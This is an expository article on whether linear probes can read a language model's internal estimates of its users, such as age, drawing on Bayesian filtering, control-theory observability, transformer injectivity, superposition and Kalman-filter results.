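# Can probes recover a language model's estimates of its environment and its users?

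## What a probe reads, and the three links it depends on

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. Good predictions often depend on facts that the text never states, such as the position on a board when the model sees only a list of moves, whether a request comes from a customer or a tester, or how old the person typing is. Each of these is a hidden variable, a fact that shapes the input but may not appear in it. Researchers who want to know what a model has inferred about a hidden variable can ask the model or look inside it. The simplest tool for looking inside is a probe, a small statistical model that researchers train to predict the variable from numbers the network computes while it processes the text. Control engineers have long studied the related problem of when a machine's measured outputs are enough to work out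 its internal state.

If someone asks a chatbot how big the biggest dinosaur was and whether it could eat a whole car, the writer is probably a child, and the chatbot may need to act on that even though the message gives no age. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (2026) describes a system that has to decide whether a speaker is under 18 from dialogue alone, without account checks, facial signals or device data. *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it*, a small study on the forum LessWrong, looked for inferences about the user's age inside Llama-3.2-3B. It trained probes on each of the model's 28 layers, using 600 synthetic conversations with users in four age groups. Some of the probes identified the age group with 95% accuracy, but when asked outright for the user's age group, the same model answered "child" for almost everyone.

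### From text to activations

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Most language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts. The attention part gathers information from the vectors at the current position and at earlier ones. The other part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there:

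vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

This running total at each token position is the residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a communication channel shared by all the components, since later layers can use whatever an earlier layer adds to it. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at one layer and one token position, and most probes use activations from the residual stream. Many researchers take them at the last token of the prompt because, as Ding and Zhang (2026) explain in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, attention has given that position access to every earlier token, and the model produces its next token from there.

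### Training and scoring

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. If the variable is a quantity, that sum is the prediction. If the variable is yes-or-no, logistic regression converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Training changes only the probe's weights and constant, leaving the language model unchanged.

*LUMOS* (2026) uses a typical method to read whether an answer is correct. It pairs every question with one correct and one incorrect answer, runs the model on each question-answer pair and saves the last token's activation from every layer. It then fits a separate logistic regression for each layer, picks the best layer on a development set and measures final performance on a test set. The separate sets matter because an activation can hold thousands of numbers, so a probe trained on only a few hundred conversations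 can easily fit accidental patterns in them. Choosing the best of 28 layers also makes it more likely that the selected probe scored well by chance.

Three scores are common. Accuracy is the share of held-out cases that the probe classifies correctly. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher probe score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For quantities the usual score is R²:

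R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the prediction) / (variance of the variable)

An R² of 0 means the predictions are no better than guessing the average every time, and an R² of 1 means they are exact. Scores in between are harder to interpret. Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a raw score has no fixed meaning, because 0.6 can be close to the best the input allows on one dataset and a poor score on another.

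### The fact, the best estimate and the model's estimate

The phrase "what the model inferred about the user" tends to conflate three things, which a small example can separate. A child and a parent share a keyboard, and the same person types the next message with probability 0.9. Each message is either playful (A) or businesslike (B). The child sends an A with probability 0.8, and the parent does so with probability 0.2. This is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unseen states with fixed probabilities and emits a visible symbol from each.

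An observer who knows all these numbers, but cannot see the keyboard, starts with a probability of 0.5 that the child is typing. An A arrives. Bayes' rule weighs each possibility by how likely it made that message:

P(child) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80

Before the next message the keyboard may change hands. The child will be typing if the child was there and stayed, or if the parent was there and left:

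P(child) = 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.74

Then a second A arrives:

P(child) = (0.74 × 0.8) / (0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2) ≈ 0.92

The observer's probability distribution over the hidden states is called a belief state, and a procedure that updates it with each observation is called a filter. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write this update for any number of states as one matrix multiplication followed by a rescaling that makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. They also suggest viewing a language model's users this way, since the model has to infer from context both which user it has and that user's current state.

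If the parent then takes over and sends a B, the ideal observer's estimate drops to 0.56. A model that has learned how children and parents write, but not that the person typing can change, arrives at a different estimate.

| Latest message | Who is typing | Ideal observer's P(child) | P(child) in a model that ignores handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | child | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A | child | 0.80 | 0.80 |
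| A | child | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| B | parent | 0.56 | 0.80 |

The true hidden variable is either child or parent. The ideal estimate is the most anyone could conclude from the messages. The model's own estimate is the one the network actually computes, and it is badly off after the third message.

Most probes learn from labels of the true variable, because those are the labels people have. Such a probe can miss the model's estimate. Suppose the flawed model's activations contain its 0.80 and, separately, a trace of the latest message's type. That trace helps predict who is typing, so training gives it weight. After the B, the probe returns a figure below 0.80 and nearer to 0.56. It now predicts the typist better than the model does, but it misreports the model's estimate.

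Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, raise the same objection to probes for whether a statement is true. A researcher can label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" false, but Bissau may not have appeared in the model's training data, and the model may have no estimate of whether the statement is true. They argue that a probe trained on such labels can reflect the labellers' choices.

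*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports evidence pointing the other way. Its probes were also trained on ordinary true-or-false labels, and their readings on the model's own answers predicted whether the model would take those answers back. This suggests that the probes tracked the model's judgement even where it was wrong. This can happen when the model agrees with the labels on most of the training examples, because a probe that reads the model's judgement then scores nearly as well as one that reads the truth. Only cases where the model is mistaken can distinguish the two, and a test set on which the model is nearly always right has very few of them.

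The other two targets, the ideal estimate and the model's own estimate, need different labels. Shai and colleagues could calculate the ideal estimate for every input because they had built the process that generated their data. They fitted a linear map from activations to belief states, then refitted it on 20% of the data and found a similar error on the remaining 80%. Nobody can calculate the ideal estimate for real conversations. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) label the model's own estimate using its answers to questions about the user because, they write, a belief about a user "has no external ground truth".

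A probe's score depends on the choice of target. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained one language model to answer questions about a second model's activations. On real conversations, its answers matched the users' stated gender 61% of the time and the gender implied by the second model's replies 73% of the time.

### Three links, any of which can fail

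A probe can recover a model's estimate of a variable only if the input contains evidence about that variable, the activations retain what the model inferred from the evidence, and the probe belongs to a class of functions that can extract the estimate.

**Evidence in the input.** The input must contain evidence about what the model is estimating. If the child and the parent both sent an A half the time, the observer's estimate would stay at 0.5 after every message, and no model, however large, could do better. A model might still have a default, as Choi and colleagues found when theirs tended to assume a user was in the USA if nothing suggested otherwise. But a default that is the same in every conversation gives a probe no differences to detect.

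Weak evidence also limits the score. After a single message in the keyboard example, the ideal observer names the right person 80% of the time. The variance of the true answer is 0.25 before the message and 0.16 after it, so the best possible R² is 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 0.36. Garg calls this limit the ceiling. A transformer computes its activations from the input, so they cannot contain more information about the variable than the input does. The same activations could score 1 against the ideal estimate, because that estimate is a function of the messages. A score of 0.36 against the truth may therefore mean that the model computed the ideal estimate and the probe recovered it exactly.

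**Retention in the activations.** A model can compute an estimate and then discard it, or keep it in activations that the probe doesn't read. For one of their artificial processes, Shai and colleagues could not recover the belief state well from any single layer, but they could when they joined the activations of all the layers into one vector. A probe on the final layer alone would have suggested that the model had no such estimate. A probe can also miss an estimate by reading the wrong token. One of the flawed assumptions that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad identify in the field is that the signal is always at the last token.

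**Extraction by the probe.** Whether a probe can recover an estimate also depends on how the network stores it. If the network stores the logarithm of the odds, P(child)/P(parent), as one direction in the activation, a logistic probe can recover the exact probability, while a plain linear regression can only approximate it. Linear probes cannot read some other encodings at all. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the same artificial process perfectly but does not represent the belief state linearly. More flexible probes can read such encodings, but Garg notes that they can also learn the task themselves, in which case a high score shows only that the activation contained the information needed to compute the estimate.

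A low probe score does not show which link failed. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) acknowledges that low accuracy in its own probes means either that the network did not capture the information or that a linear probe cannot recover it. Individual readings are also ambiguous. An output of 0.5 may mean that the model is undecided or, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad warn, that the probe cannot tell the classes apart.

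### Whether the model uses what the probe extracts

Even when all three links hold, the model may not use the estimate. Ding and Zhang gave eight models 80 questions about causes in invented worlds, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. In every model, a linear probe recovered the answer that the prompt supported at least 96.9% of the time, but the models' own yes-or-no answers were right between 35% and 52.5% of the time.

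A probe score is a correlation, so testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention. Ding and Zhang tried several on a model with 7 billion parameters. Removing a direction they had previously identified from the model's activations eliminated 96% of the difference between its predictions for paired prompts with cause and effect swapped. Pushing the activations along that direction barely changed the yes-or-no answers, while copying in the whole activation from a matching question about ordinary facts corrected 57% of the answers the model had got wrong. The direction therefore plays some part in the computation but does not control the answer by itself. It also depends on phrasing, since a probe fitted to one wording of the questions averaged only 67% on other wordings, where chance is about 50%.

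### Observability and readability

"Observability" has several meanings in this literature. In control theory, a system is observable when different initial states always produce different outputs, so that the initial state can in principle be worked out from the outputs. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) applies that definition to language models, with the generated text as the output. It distinguishes observability from reconstructibility, which requires recovering the later states but not necessarily the initial one. The paper also proves that a system prompt the user cannot see makes the model unobservable, because several internal histories can then lead to the same visible text.

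*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) uses "observability" in a weaker sense, to mean how well a linear probe predicts a model's error on each token beyond what the model's confidence and the size of the activation already explain. Carmichael states that this measures what a linear readout can extract, not what the model's computation uses. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in a third way, calling a tool for inspecting a model an "observability interface".

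Carmichael's property is better called readability, meaning how well a given class of probe can extract a variable from activations. Observability can then keep its control-theory meaning. The two properties differ because measurements may completely determine a state that no linear probe can read.

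## Theory: when a hidden state can be worked out from what is measured

Suppose a car is moving along a straight road at constant speed. Two readings of its position, a second apart, are enough to work out its speed, but no number of speed readings is enough to work out its position. Control theory has a test that distinguishes these cases before any measurements are taken, and a closely related test shows when a linear probe can recover a variable from activations.

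### The rank condition

The test is for linear systems. The state x of such a system is a list of n numbers. At each step a fixed matrix A turns x into the next state x′, and a sensor gives a measurement y, which depends on the state through a second matrix C:

x′ = Ax,  y = Cx

The measurements are Cx₀, CAx₀, CA²x₀ and so on, where x₀ is the initial state. Stacking the matrices C, CA, CA², …, CAⁿ⁻¹ gives the observability matrix O, and the first n measurements together equal Ox₀. The system is observable exactly when O has rank n, meaning that n of its rows are independent (Mabrok and Zafari, 2025, *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*). The first n measurements then determine x₀. If the rank is lower, some change to x₀ leaves every measurement the same. Taking more measurements doesn't help, because Aⁿ is always a weighted sum of lower powers of A, so each later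 measurement is a weighted sum of earlier ones.

The car's state has two numbers, position and velocity. Each second, the position changes by the velocity and the velocity stays the same, so A has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1).

| Sensor | C | CA | Rank of O | What the readings determine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | position and velocity |
| Velocity | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | velocity only |

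Position readings of 3 metres and then, one second later, 5 metres mean the car started at 3 metres and moves at 2 metres per second. Velocity readings of 2, 2 and 2 fit a car that started at 3 metres just as well as one that started at 300.

A probe rarely needs to recover the whole state from a model's activations; a researcher may want only the user's age. In control theory, functional observability means that a target z = Fx can be worked out from the measurements, even if the rest of the state x can't. *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks* (2022) gives the condition that adding the rows of F to O must not raise O's rank. With the velocity sensor, velocity meets this condition because its row (0, 1) is already in O, but position does not because adding (1, 0) would raise the rank from 1 to 2. For nonlinear systems, *On Functional Observability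 of Nonlinear Systems and the Design of Functional Observers* (2025) requires that different values of the target never produce the same measurements.

Reconstructibility concerns the current state rather than the initial one, so a system can be reconstructible without being observable. Imagine a memory with two slots and a sensor that reads only slot 2. At each step, the number in slot 2 moves to slot 1, and slot 2 resets to zero. The system is not observable, because the first step overwrites the number initially in slot 1 and the sensor never reads it. But after that step the observer knows the whole current state, because slot 1 holds the number the sensor read before the step and slot 2 holds zero.

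### Language models as dynamical systems

A language model's context window, the stretch of recent text it works from, behaves much like this memory. Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2025) build on the likeness in *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models*, the published version of their paper on "meanings and feelings". They write the model as a system with feedback:

y(t) = φ(x(t)),  u(t) = π(y(t)),  x(t+1) = Ax(t) + bu(t)

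The state x(t) is the last c tokens, where c is the length of the window. The network φ computes a vector y(t) from them, and the rule π turns that vector into the next token u(t). The matrix A drops the oldest token and shifts the others by one place, and b puts the new token at the end.

By their Theorem 1, for any deterministic φ and π, an observer of the output can reconstruct the last t tokens of the state after t steps, and the whole state once t reaches c. This is because every output token enters the window, so after c steps the window contains only tokens the observer has already read. The original prompt has dropped out by then, so the observer can recover the initial state only if shown the prompt.

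The theorem is weaker than the phrase "language models are observable" suggests, because the state it concerns is text, which Liu and colleagues call "just a copy of the data". An observer who also has the model's weights can rerun the network on that text and get the same activations, but would still not know what those activations represent. The guarantee also may not cover the full state until the model has produced a lot of output. With a window of 100,000 tokens, an observer who missed the prompt needs 100,000 tokens of output.

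Even this guarantee depends on the model feeding back words. Theorem 2 in the preprint by Liu and colleagues covers a model that feeds back a continuous vector Ky(t), where K is a matrix, instead of choosing a token. It states that some choices of K and φ make the model neither observable nor reconstructible. The proof constructs a system whose state never leaves a certain region and whose visible output is the same everywhere in that region, so the output carries no information about the state. The proof doesn't establish how often this would happen in trained models of this type.

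A more common problem is the hidden system prompt, an instruction that a developer places before the conversation, often out of the user's sight. Liu and colleagues represent it as an extra slot in the window that the user cannot read and that may change as the model runs. They gave GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B sentences from a standard sentiment dataset as user prompts and varied the content of the hidden slot. The models always chose their most likely next token. For outputs of up to 100 tokens, Liu and colleagues counted how many of the different internal histories led to exactly the same text.

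| What the user cannot see | Largest indistinguishable set, GPT-2 | Largest indistinguishable set, LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed token | 35% | 20% |
| One fixed vector, the average of ten random tokens | 70% | 15% |
| How many top-ranked tokens from the last step go into a one-step memory | about 80% | about 30% |

The first row means that about 35 of the 100 hidden tokens tried in GPT-2 produced identical output. The third row compares only 20 settings, so 80% is about 16 of them. Each figure covers only the largest group of prompts that shared an output, so many of the other hidden prompts may have been easy to tell apart. A single arbitrary token is a very weak system prompt. Always choosing the top token also hides any change in the probabilities that leaves the same token on top.

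A well-chosen user prompt reveals much more. When Liu and colleagues optimised the prompt to make GPT-2 respond differently to different hidden tokens, the largest indistinguishable set shrank to about 1% of the 1,000 candidates. However, the optimised prompt was a set of continuous vectors, which a user could not type, and it worked poorly on the models with a hidden memory.

### When the sensor is the activations

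So far, the observer has had only text. One token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry at most about 16 bits, while the vector used to choose it contains hundreds or thousands of numbers. A probe reads that vector directly, before most of its information is lost in the choice of a token.

In *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability–Observability Tests*, Hamadouche and Hussain (2026) studied small image classifiers, not language models. They counted the directions in each hidden layer that both varied across the data and influenced the output scores. A network for handwritten digits had 277 such directions out of 1,024 dimensions, and a larger network for photographs had 1,339 out of 4,608. New networks with only that many dimensions were nearly as accurate, at 95.45% against 96.60% on the digits. A direction can therefore vary with the input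 but barely affect the output. A probe can read such a direction even when the output shows no sign of it, but the network may make little use of that information.

The input still sets the upper limit, and the data-processing inequality gives that limit exactly. Write T for the hidden variable, S for the text and f(S) for the activations that the network computes from it. Then

I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

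where I is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the keyboard example, the observer starts with one bit of uncertainty about who is typing, and the first message reduces it to 0.72 bits. The message carries 0.28 bits about the typist, and no layer of any network that reads only this message can carry more.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the activations carry this maximum amount of information, provided that every sentence produces a distinct activation. The activation then identifies the sentence, and so contains all the information that the sentence does. They concluded from this that probing representations for linguistic properties "may not be a well grounded enterprise at all".

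Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one, no two different prompts within the context window give the same activation at the last token. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. The theorem covers the usual kind of language model, a transformer that reads from left to right, starts from random weights and trains for any finite number of gradient steps of ordinary size.

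The proof starts with the squared distance between the last-token activations of any two different prompts. This distance is a real-analytic function of the weights, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero for every setting of the weights or zero only on a set with no volume, as a curve has no area. One setting that gives the prompts different activations rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in their last token, the network can pass that token's vector through. If they differ earlier, an attention head can copy the first mismatch to the last position. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same activation. The probability stays zero after training because gradient descent can stretch and bend a region of possible weights but, apart from exceptions that have no volume, cannot flatten it onto the set where the activations match.

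Consistent with the theorem, Nikolaou and colleagues compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found no collisions in any model or layer they tested. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers the prompt from the activations at every position of one layer. Starting at the first position, it tries candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed activation, then moves to the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Recovering the prompt from the last token's activation alone is possible in principle, but they leave finding an efficient method to future work.

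*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers are invertible only when their inputs are restricted to actual text, not on arbitrary continuous inputs. Numerical precision matters too. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also found no collisions at full precision or when activations were rounded to 8 bits, but did find some at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. The pairs of prompts that were hardest to separate moved closer together as the context grew longer. A probe fitted on a few hundred noisy examples may not be able to tell apart two prompts whose hidden states differ only slightly.

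Nikolaou and colleagues write that if probes fail, "it is not because the information is missing". That is true of information in the prompt, but it doesn't show that the model has inferred anything. The theorem holds at initialisation, so even a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about children or parents, retains every detail of the conversation. Someone with unlimited computing power could recover the messages from its activations and apply Bayes' rule to them to get the ideal estimate, although the network never computed any estimate. Training can change how easily a readout of limited power can recover that estimate.

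Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) make this idea precise in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. An encrypted message contains as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, but a reader without the key can do nothing with it. They fix a family V of allowed predictors and define the usable information about Y in X as

(lowest average loss in predicting Y without X) − (lowest average loss with X)

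where both predictions must come from V. If V contains every possible predictor, this equals mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with a squared-error loss, it equals the best achievable R² times the variance of Y. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase with processing, since decrypting a message makes it more useful to the reader. A network's layers can do the same for a linear probe, although they add nothing to the information in the prompt.

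Researchers disagree about which probe to use. Pimentel and colleagues recommend the probe with the best score, however complex, because it gives the tightest estimate of mutual information. That is right if mutual information is the quantity of interest, but it seems the wrong quantity for a question about the model's own estimate, because the map from input to hidden state is injective, which fixes the mutual information in advance. The restriction on the probe is then part of the question, and choosing a linear probe means asking whether the model has already done all the nonlinear computation.

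### The linear readout condition

When can a linear probe recover a target exactly? Suppose the activation h is a sum of two parts:

h = Mz + Nn

Here z is the target, a list of k numbers, and n is everything else that affects the activation. The columns of M are the directions in which the network writes the target, and the columns of N are the directions in which it writes the rest. A linear probe is a matrix W, and its output is

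Wh = WMz + WNn

For this to equal z whatever the values of z and n, W must satisfy WM = I, where I is the identity matrix, and WN = 0. The probe has to pass the target through unchanged and cancel everything else. Such a W exists exactly when

rank[M N] = k + rank N

where [M N] is the matrix made by placing M and N side by side.

To see why, first assume that W exists. If Mz + Nn = 0, multiplying by W gives z = 0. So the directions in M are independent of one another and of everything in N, and the ranks add. Now assume instead that the ranks add. Then any activation of this form splits in only one way into a target part and a remainder, and W can be the map that returns z from the target part and ignores the remainder.

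This is the functional observability condition again, for a single measurement. The full state is (z, n), the sensor matrix is [M N], and the target matrix F picks out z. Appending the rows of F to the sensor matrix gives a matrix of rank k + rank N, and the condition holds exactly when [M N] alone has the same rank.

The target directions need not be at right angles to the others. In a two-dimensional activation, let M = (1, 0) and N = (1, 1). The probe W = (1, −1) gives 1 on M and 0 on N, so it recovers the target exactly even though the two directions are only 45 degrees apart. The probe's direction differs from the direction in which the network writes the target. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) call these the probe vector and the representation vector in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, and prove that the two can be almost perpendicular.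 A researcher who wants to change the target inside the model should therefore not assume that the probe's weights give the right direction for the change.

The rank condition does not account for noise. If N is (1, 0.01), the ranks still add and an exact probe still exists. That probe is W = (1, −100), so an error of 0.01 in the activation's second number shifts its reading by one unit.

A good score doesn't prove that the condition holds, either. Suppose the activation is a single number, h = z + n, and n equals z in all the available data. The probe h/2 is then perfect, even on held-out examples from the same source. Once n varies independently, the probe is wrong whenever n and z differ. No other probe can fix this, because the rank of [M N] is 1 and the condition requires 2. To test for the problem, researchers need data in which the target varies independently of the quantities that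 usually vary with it. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) uses one hidden Markov process to supply a target belief and another to supply a nuisance belief, so that the two are separated by design. A linear probe recovered the target belief with an R² of about 0.99.

### More features than dimensions

Language models probably represent far more features than they have dimensions, so the rank condition cannot hold for all of them at once. A simple example has three features in two dimensions. Their directions are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and all three features vary freely. With the first feature as the target, k is 1 and the rank of N is 2, so the condition requires a rank of 3, but a two-dimensional activation allows at most 2. Increasing all three features by the same amount does not change the activation, so no probe, linear or nonlinear, can distinguish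 all three being on from all three being off.

Now suppose that at most one feature is on at a time, with strength 1. A probe along the first direction gives 1 when the first feature is on, −0.5 when one of the others is on, and 0 when none is. A cut-off at 0.5 therefore always identifies correctly whether the first feature is on, although the probe's estimate of that feature's strength is still off by 0.5 whenever another feature is on.

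The general rule, in the notation of Garg and colleagues, is that a probe's reading for feature i is

ẑᵢ = Σⱼ zⱼ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩

where aⱼ is the representation vector of feature j, bᵢ is the probe vector of feature i, and the angle brackets stand for the inner product. The terms with j different from i are interference. If at most s features are on at a time and each interferes by less than ε/s, the total error from interference stays below ε. In a space of d dimensions, the largest inner product among m random unit vectors is roughly √(log m / d). Making that smaller than ε/s takes a number of dimensions proportional to s² log m.

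A network can hold a number of linearly readable features that grows exponentially with its width, provided that few are active at once. Garg and colleagues also prove that no arrangement of the features does much better, since a linear readout of m features, with at most s active at once, needs at least about (s²/log s) log(m/s) dimensions. A nonlinear decoder, which searches for the sparsest set of features that fits the activation, needs only about s log(m/s). Doubling the number of active features therefore requires about four times the width for linear probes and about twice the width for nonlinear ones. Adding a constant and an activation function to the probe barely changes the requirement, and the lower bound also covers yes-or-no features, so logistic probes have little advantage over linear ones.

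In some cases, then, a linear probe cannot read a variable accurately even though the network represents it along a straight line. The probe is most likely to fail when many features are active at once. For example, a user's age is harder to read from a long conversation about several topics than from a single short message, even if the model represents age the same way in both.

All of this assumes that activations are sums of features, and the researcher chooses the split into z and n. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives some reason to think that a network's features are more than a convenient description. If the features occur in enough different combinations, any other efficient set that describes the activations perfectly must use at least twice as many features for some input.

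### Probabilities and log-odds

Even if all the conditions hold for some version of the model's estimate, the researcher still has to choose the right version. For the model in the keyboard example that ignores handovers, each playful message increases the log-odds, ln(P(child)/P(parent)), by ln 4, or about 1.39, because the child is four times as likely as the parent to send such a message, but P(child) increases by a different amount each time.

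| Playful messages so far | Log-odds | Step | Probability | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | | 0.50 | |
| 1 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 2.77 | 1.39 | 0.94 | 0.14 |

A linear map, with or without a constant, turns equal steps into equal steps. If the activation contains the log-odds, a linear map to probability that is correct for the first two rows predicts 1.10 for the third. A linear map from probability to log-odds fails for the same reason. Each quantity determines the other exactly, so the activation has all the necessary information, but a linear probe for the quantity it doesn't contain has an error that no amount of training data can remove.

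That error is easy to miss because the best straight line from log-odds to probability fits these three points well, with an R² of 0.96. Extending the run to five playful messages lowers the R² to 0.73, because the probability flattens out near 1 while the log-odds keep increasing. An experiment that covers only moderate levels of confidence could therefore support either target.

There are theoretical reasons to expect activations to encode log-odds linearly. A language model's last step computes a score for each token as a linear function of the final activation, and these scores are log-probabilities up to a shared constant. In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) assume that hidden concepts generate the text, and conclude that training for next-token prediction leads to activations that match the logarithm of the concepts' posterior probabilities, up to an invertible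 linear map. Shai and colleagues, however, used the probabilities themselves as the target in their artificial processes, and a linear map fitted them well. In principle a network could represent both, in different directions or at different layers. Fitting both targets to the same activations, over a wide enough range of confidence, would show which is closer to a linear function of the activations.

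## Theory: when training for prediction produces a state estimate

A network can retain all the information needed to estimate a hidden variable without computing the estimate. Language models mostly learn by predicting the next token, without labels for the hidden variables behind the text. Theorists have asked whether this task alone leads a network to estimate those variables. The clearest answers concern linear systems, where the ideal estimate has a known formula, the Kalman filter. Many of the theorems show only that a network with the right weights could compute the filter, and very few show that training finds such weights.

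### The Kalman filter

Take a linear system like the car, and add known inputs and random noise:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t)

The input u might be the pressure on the accelerator, and the noise w disturbs the state. The sensor adds an error v to each reading:

y(t) = Cx(t) + v(t)

The Kalman filter keeps an estimate x̂(t) based on all readings before time t and updates it when the next reading arrives:

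x̂(t+1) = Ax̂(t) + Bu(t) + K[y(t) − Cx̂(t)]

The first two terms move the old estimate forward by one step, as if there were no noise. Cx̂(t) is the reading the filter expected, so the bracket is the difference between the actual reading and the expected one. The matrix K, called the gain, sets how much that difference changes the estimate. Collecting the terms in x̂(t) gives the predictor form:

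x̂(t+1) = (A − KC)x̂(t) + Bu(t) + Ky(t)

The matrix A − KC determines how quickly the filter forgets its old estimates. The gain depends on P(t), the covariance of the estimate's error:

K(t) = AP(t)Cᵀ[CP(t)Cᵀ + V]⁻¹
P(t+1) = [A − K(t)C]P(t)Aᵀ + Q

where Q and V are the covariances of w and v. Neither equation contains a reading, so an engineer can compute the gain in advance. Under standard conditions it soon settles to a constant.

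Suppose a room's temperature drifts each minute by a random amount with variance 1, and a thermometer has an error with variance 2. Once the filter has settled, its estimate before each reading also has an error with variance 2. The estimate and the reading are equally reliable, so the filter averages them, which halves the variance to 1. The next minute's drift raises it to 2 again. The gain is therefore ½, and writing out the updates gives

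x̂(t) = ½y(t−1) + ¼y(t−2) + ⅛y(t−3) + …

If the noise is Gaussian, x̂(t) is the mean of the ideal observer's belief state. Otherwise, it is only the best linear estimate from the readings.

### What a transformer can compute

Goel and Bartlett (2023), in *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?*, separate three questions about an architecture: what it can represent, what it learns from data, and how well the result generalises. They answer only the first. Their transformer has a single attention block that reads H tokens, each holding an earlier estimate and the reading that came with it. From each pair it computes x̃(i), the estimate that one Kalman step would give. It then outputs a weighted average of these, with weights proportional to

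exp(−β‖x̃(i) − x̃(t)‖²)

where x̃(t) comes from the latest pair. This is kernel smoothing, which averages data points according to how close they are to a chosen point. Attention can do it exactly because attention weights are exponentials of products between token vectors, and a squared distance is a sum of such products if each vector also includes the squares and cross-products of its entries.

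A larger β brings the average closer to x̃(t), the ordinary Kalman step. Each step adds an error of at most H/√(2eβ), which fades over later steps. In the temperature example an error halves every minute, so the total never exceeds 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 times the one-step bound. With ten tokens, a β of about 7,400 is enough to keep the transformer within 0.1 degrees of the Kalman filter at all times.

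Goel and Bartlett assume that the system is observable, which guarantees that some gain K makes errors fade. But for the car with only a velocity sensor, A − KC leaves an error in position unchanged whatever K is, so small errors can accumulate.

We can infer little about language models from this result. The weights contain A, C and K, so whoever builds the transformer must already know the system. The transformer also receives its own previous estimates as inputs, while a language model receives only text. With H = 1 it is exactly the Kalman filter, so looking back at earlier tokens doesn't help it. *Transformers Can Solve Non-Linear and Non-Markovian Filtering Problems in Continuous Time* (Horvath, Kratsios and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for a broad class of nonlinear systems whose ideal estimates are still Gaussian. Its theorem also shows that suitable weights exist, and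 it relies on two specially designed attention layers.

In *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators*, Akram and Vikalo (2024) ask whether one transformer can filter many systems when its input describes each system. They break the Kalman equations into multiplications, divisions, transposes and weighted sums, and show that attention heads can approximate each operation. With one sensor reading at a time, the matrix inverse in the Kalman gain becomes a division. They stress that these derivations are "not convergence or learning guarantees".

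Akram and Vikalo also trained a 32-layer transformer on random systems with eight-dimensional states. Each example came from a new system, and the network predicted the next output from up to 40 earlier ones. When the input included the system's matrices, the network's predictions approached the Kalman filter's as the context grew. Leaving out the noise covariances made little difference. When they also left out the matrix that maps each state to the next, the predictions were closest to those of stochastic gradient descent, a regression method that ignores the dynamics. For two-dimensional states, the same network, still without this information, came close to a Kalman filter that had all of it.

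So training can produce predictions like a filter's, at least for small problems. But these comparisons concern outputs, and two networks can give the same outputs while storing different information. Akram and Vikalo got accurate state estimates from a transformer, but they trained that one on the states themselves. *On the Generalization Properties of Selective State-Space Models for Filtering Tasks* (2026) studies a recurrent alternative to the transformer and proves that a model trained on many sampled systems can generalise to new ones from the same distribution if the effect of a system's starting state fades exponentially.

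### What training finds in a linear network

Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States*, prove a result about the hidden layer itself. Their network is much simpler than a transformer. It trains on one long record of inputs and outputs, without seeing the states or the system's matrices. At time t it takes a vector z(t) containing the last L outputs and inputs, multiplies it by a matrix G₁ to get h hidden numbers, and multiplies those by G₂ to predict the next H outputs:

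prediction = G₂G₁z(t)

Training minimises the squared error, with a limit on the size of the weights.

To see why the hidden numbers should have anything to do with the state, substitute the Kalman update into itself L times:

x̂(t) = Rz(t) + (A − KC)ᴸx̂(t−L)

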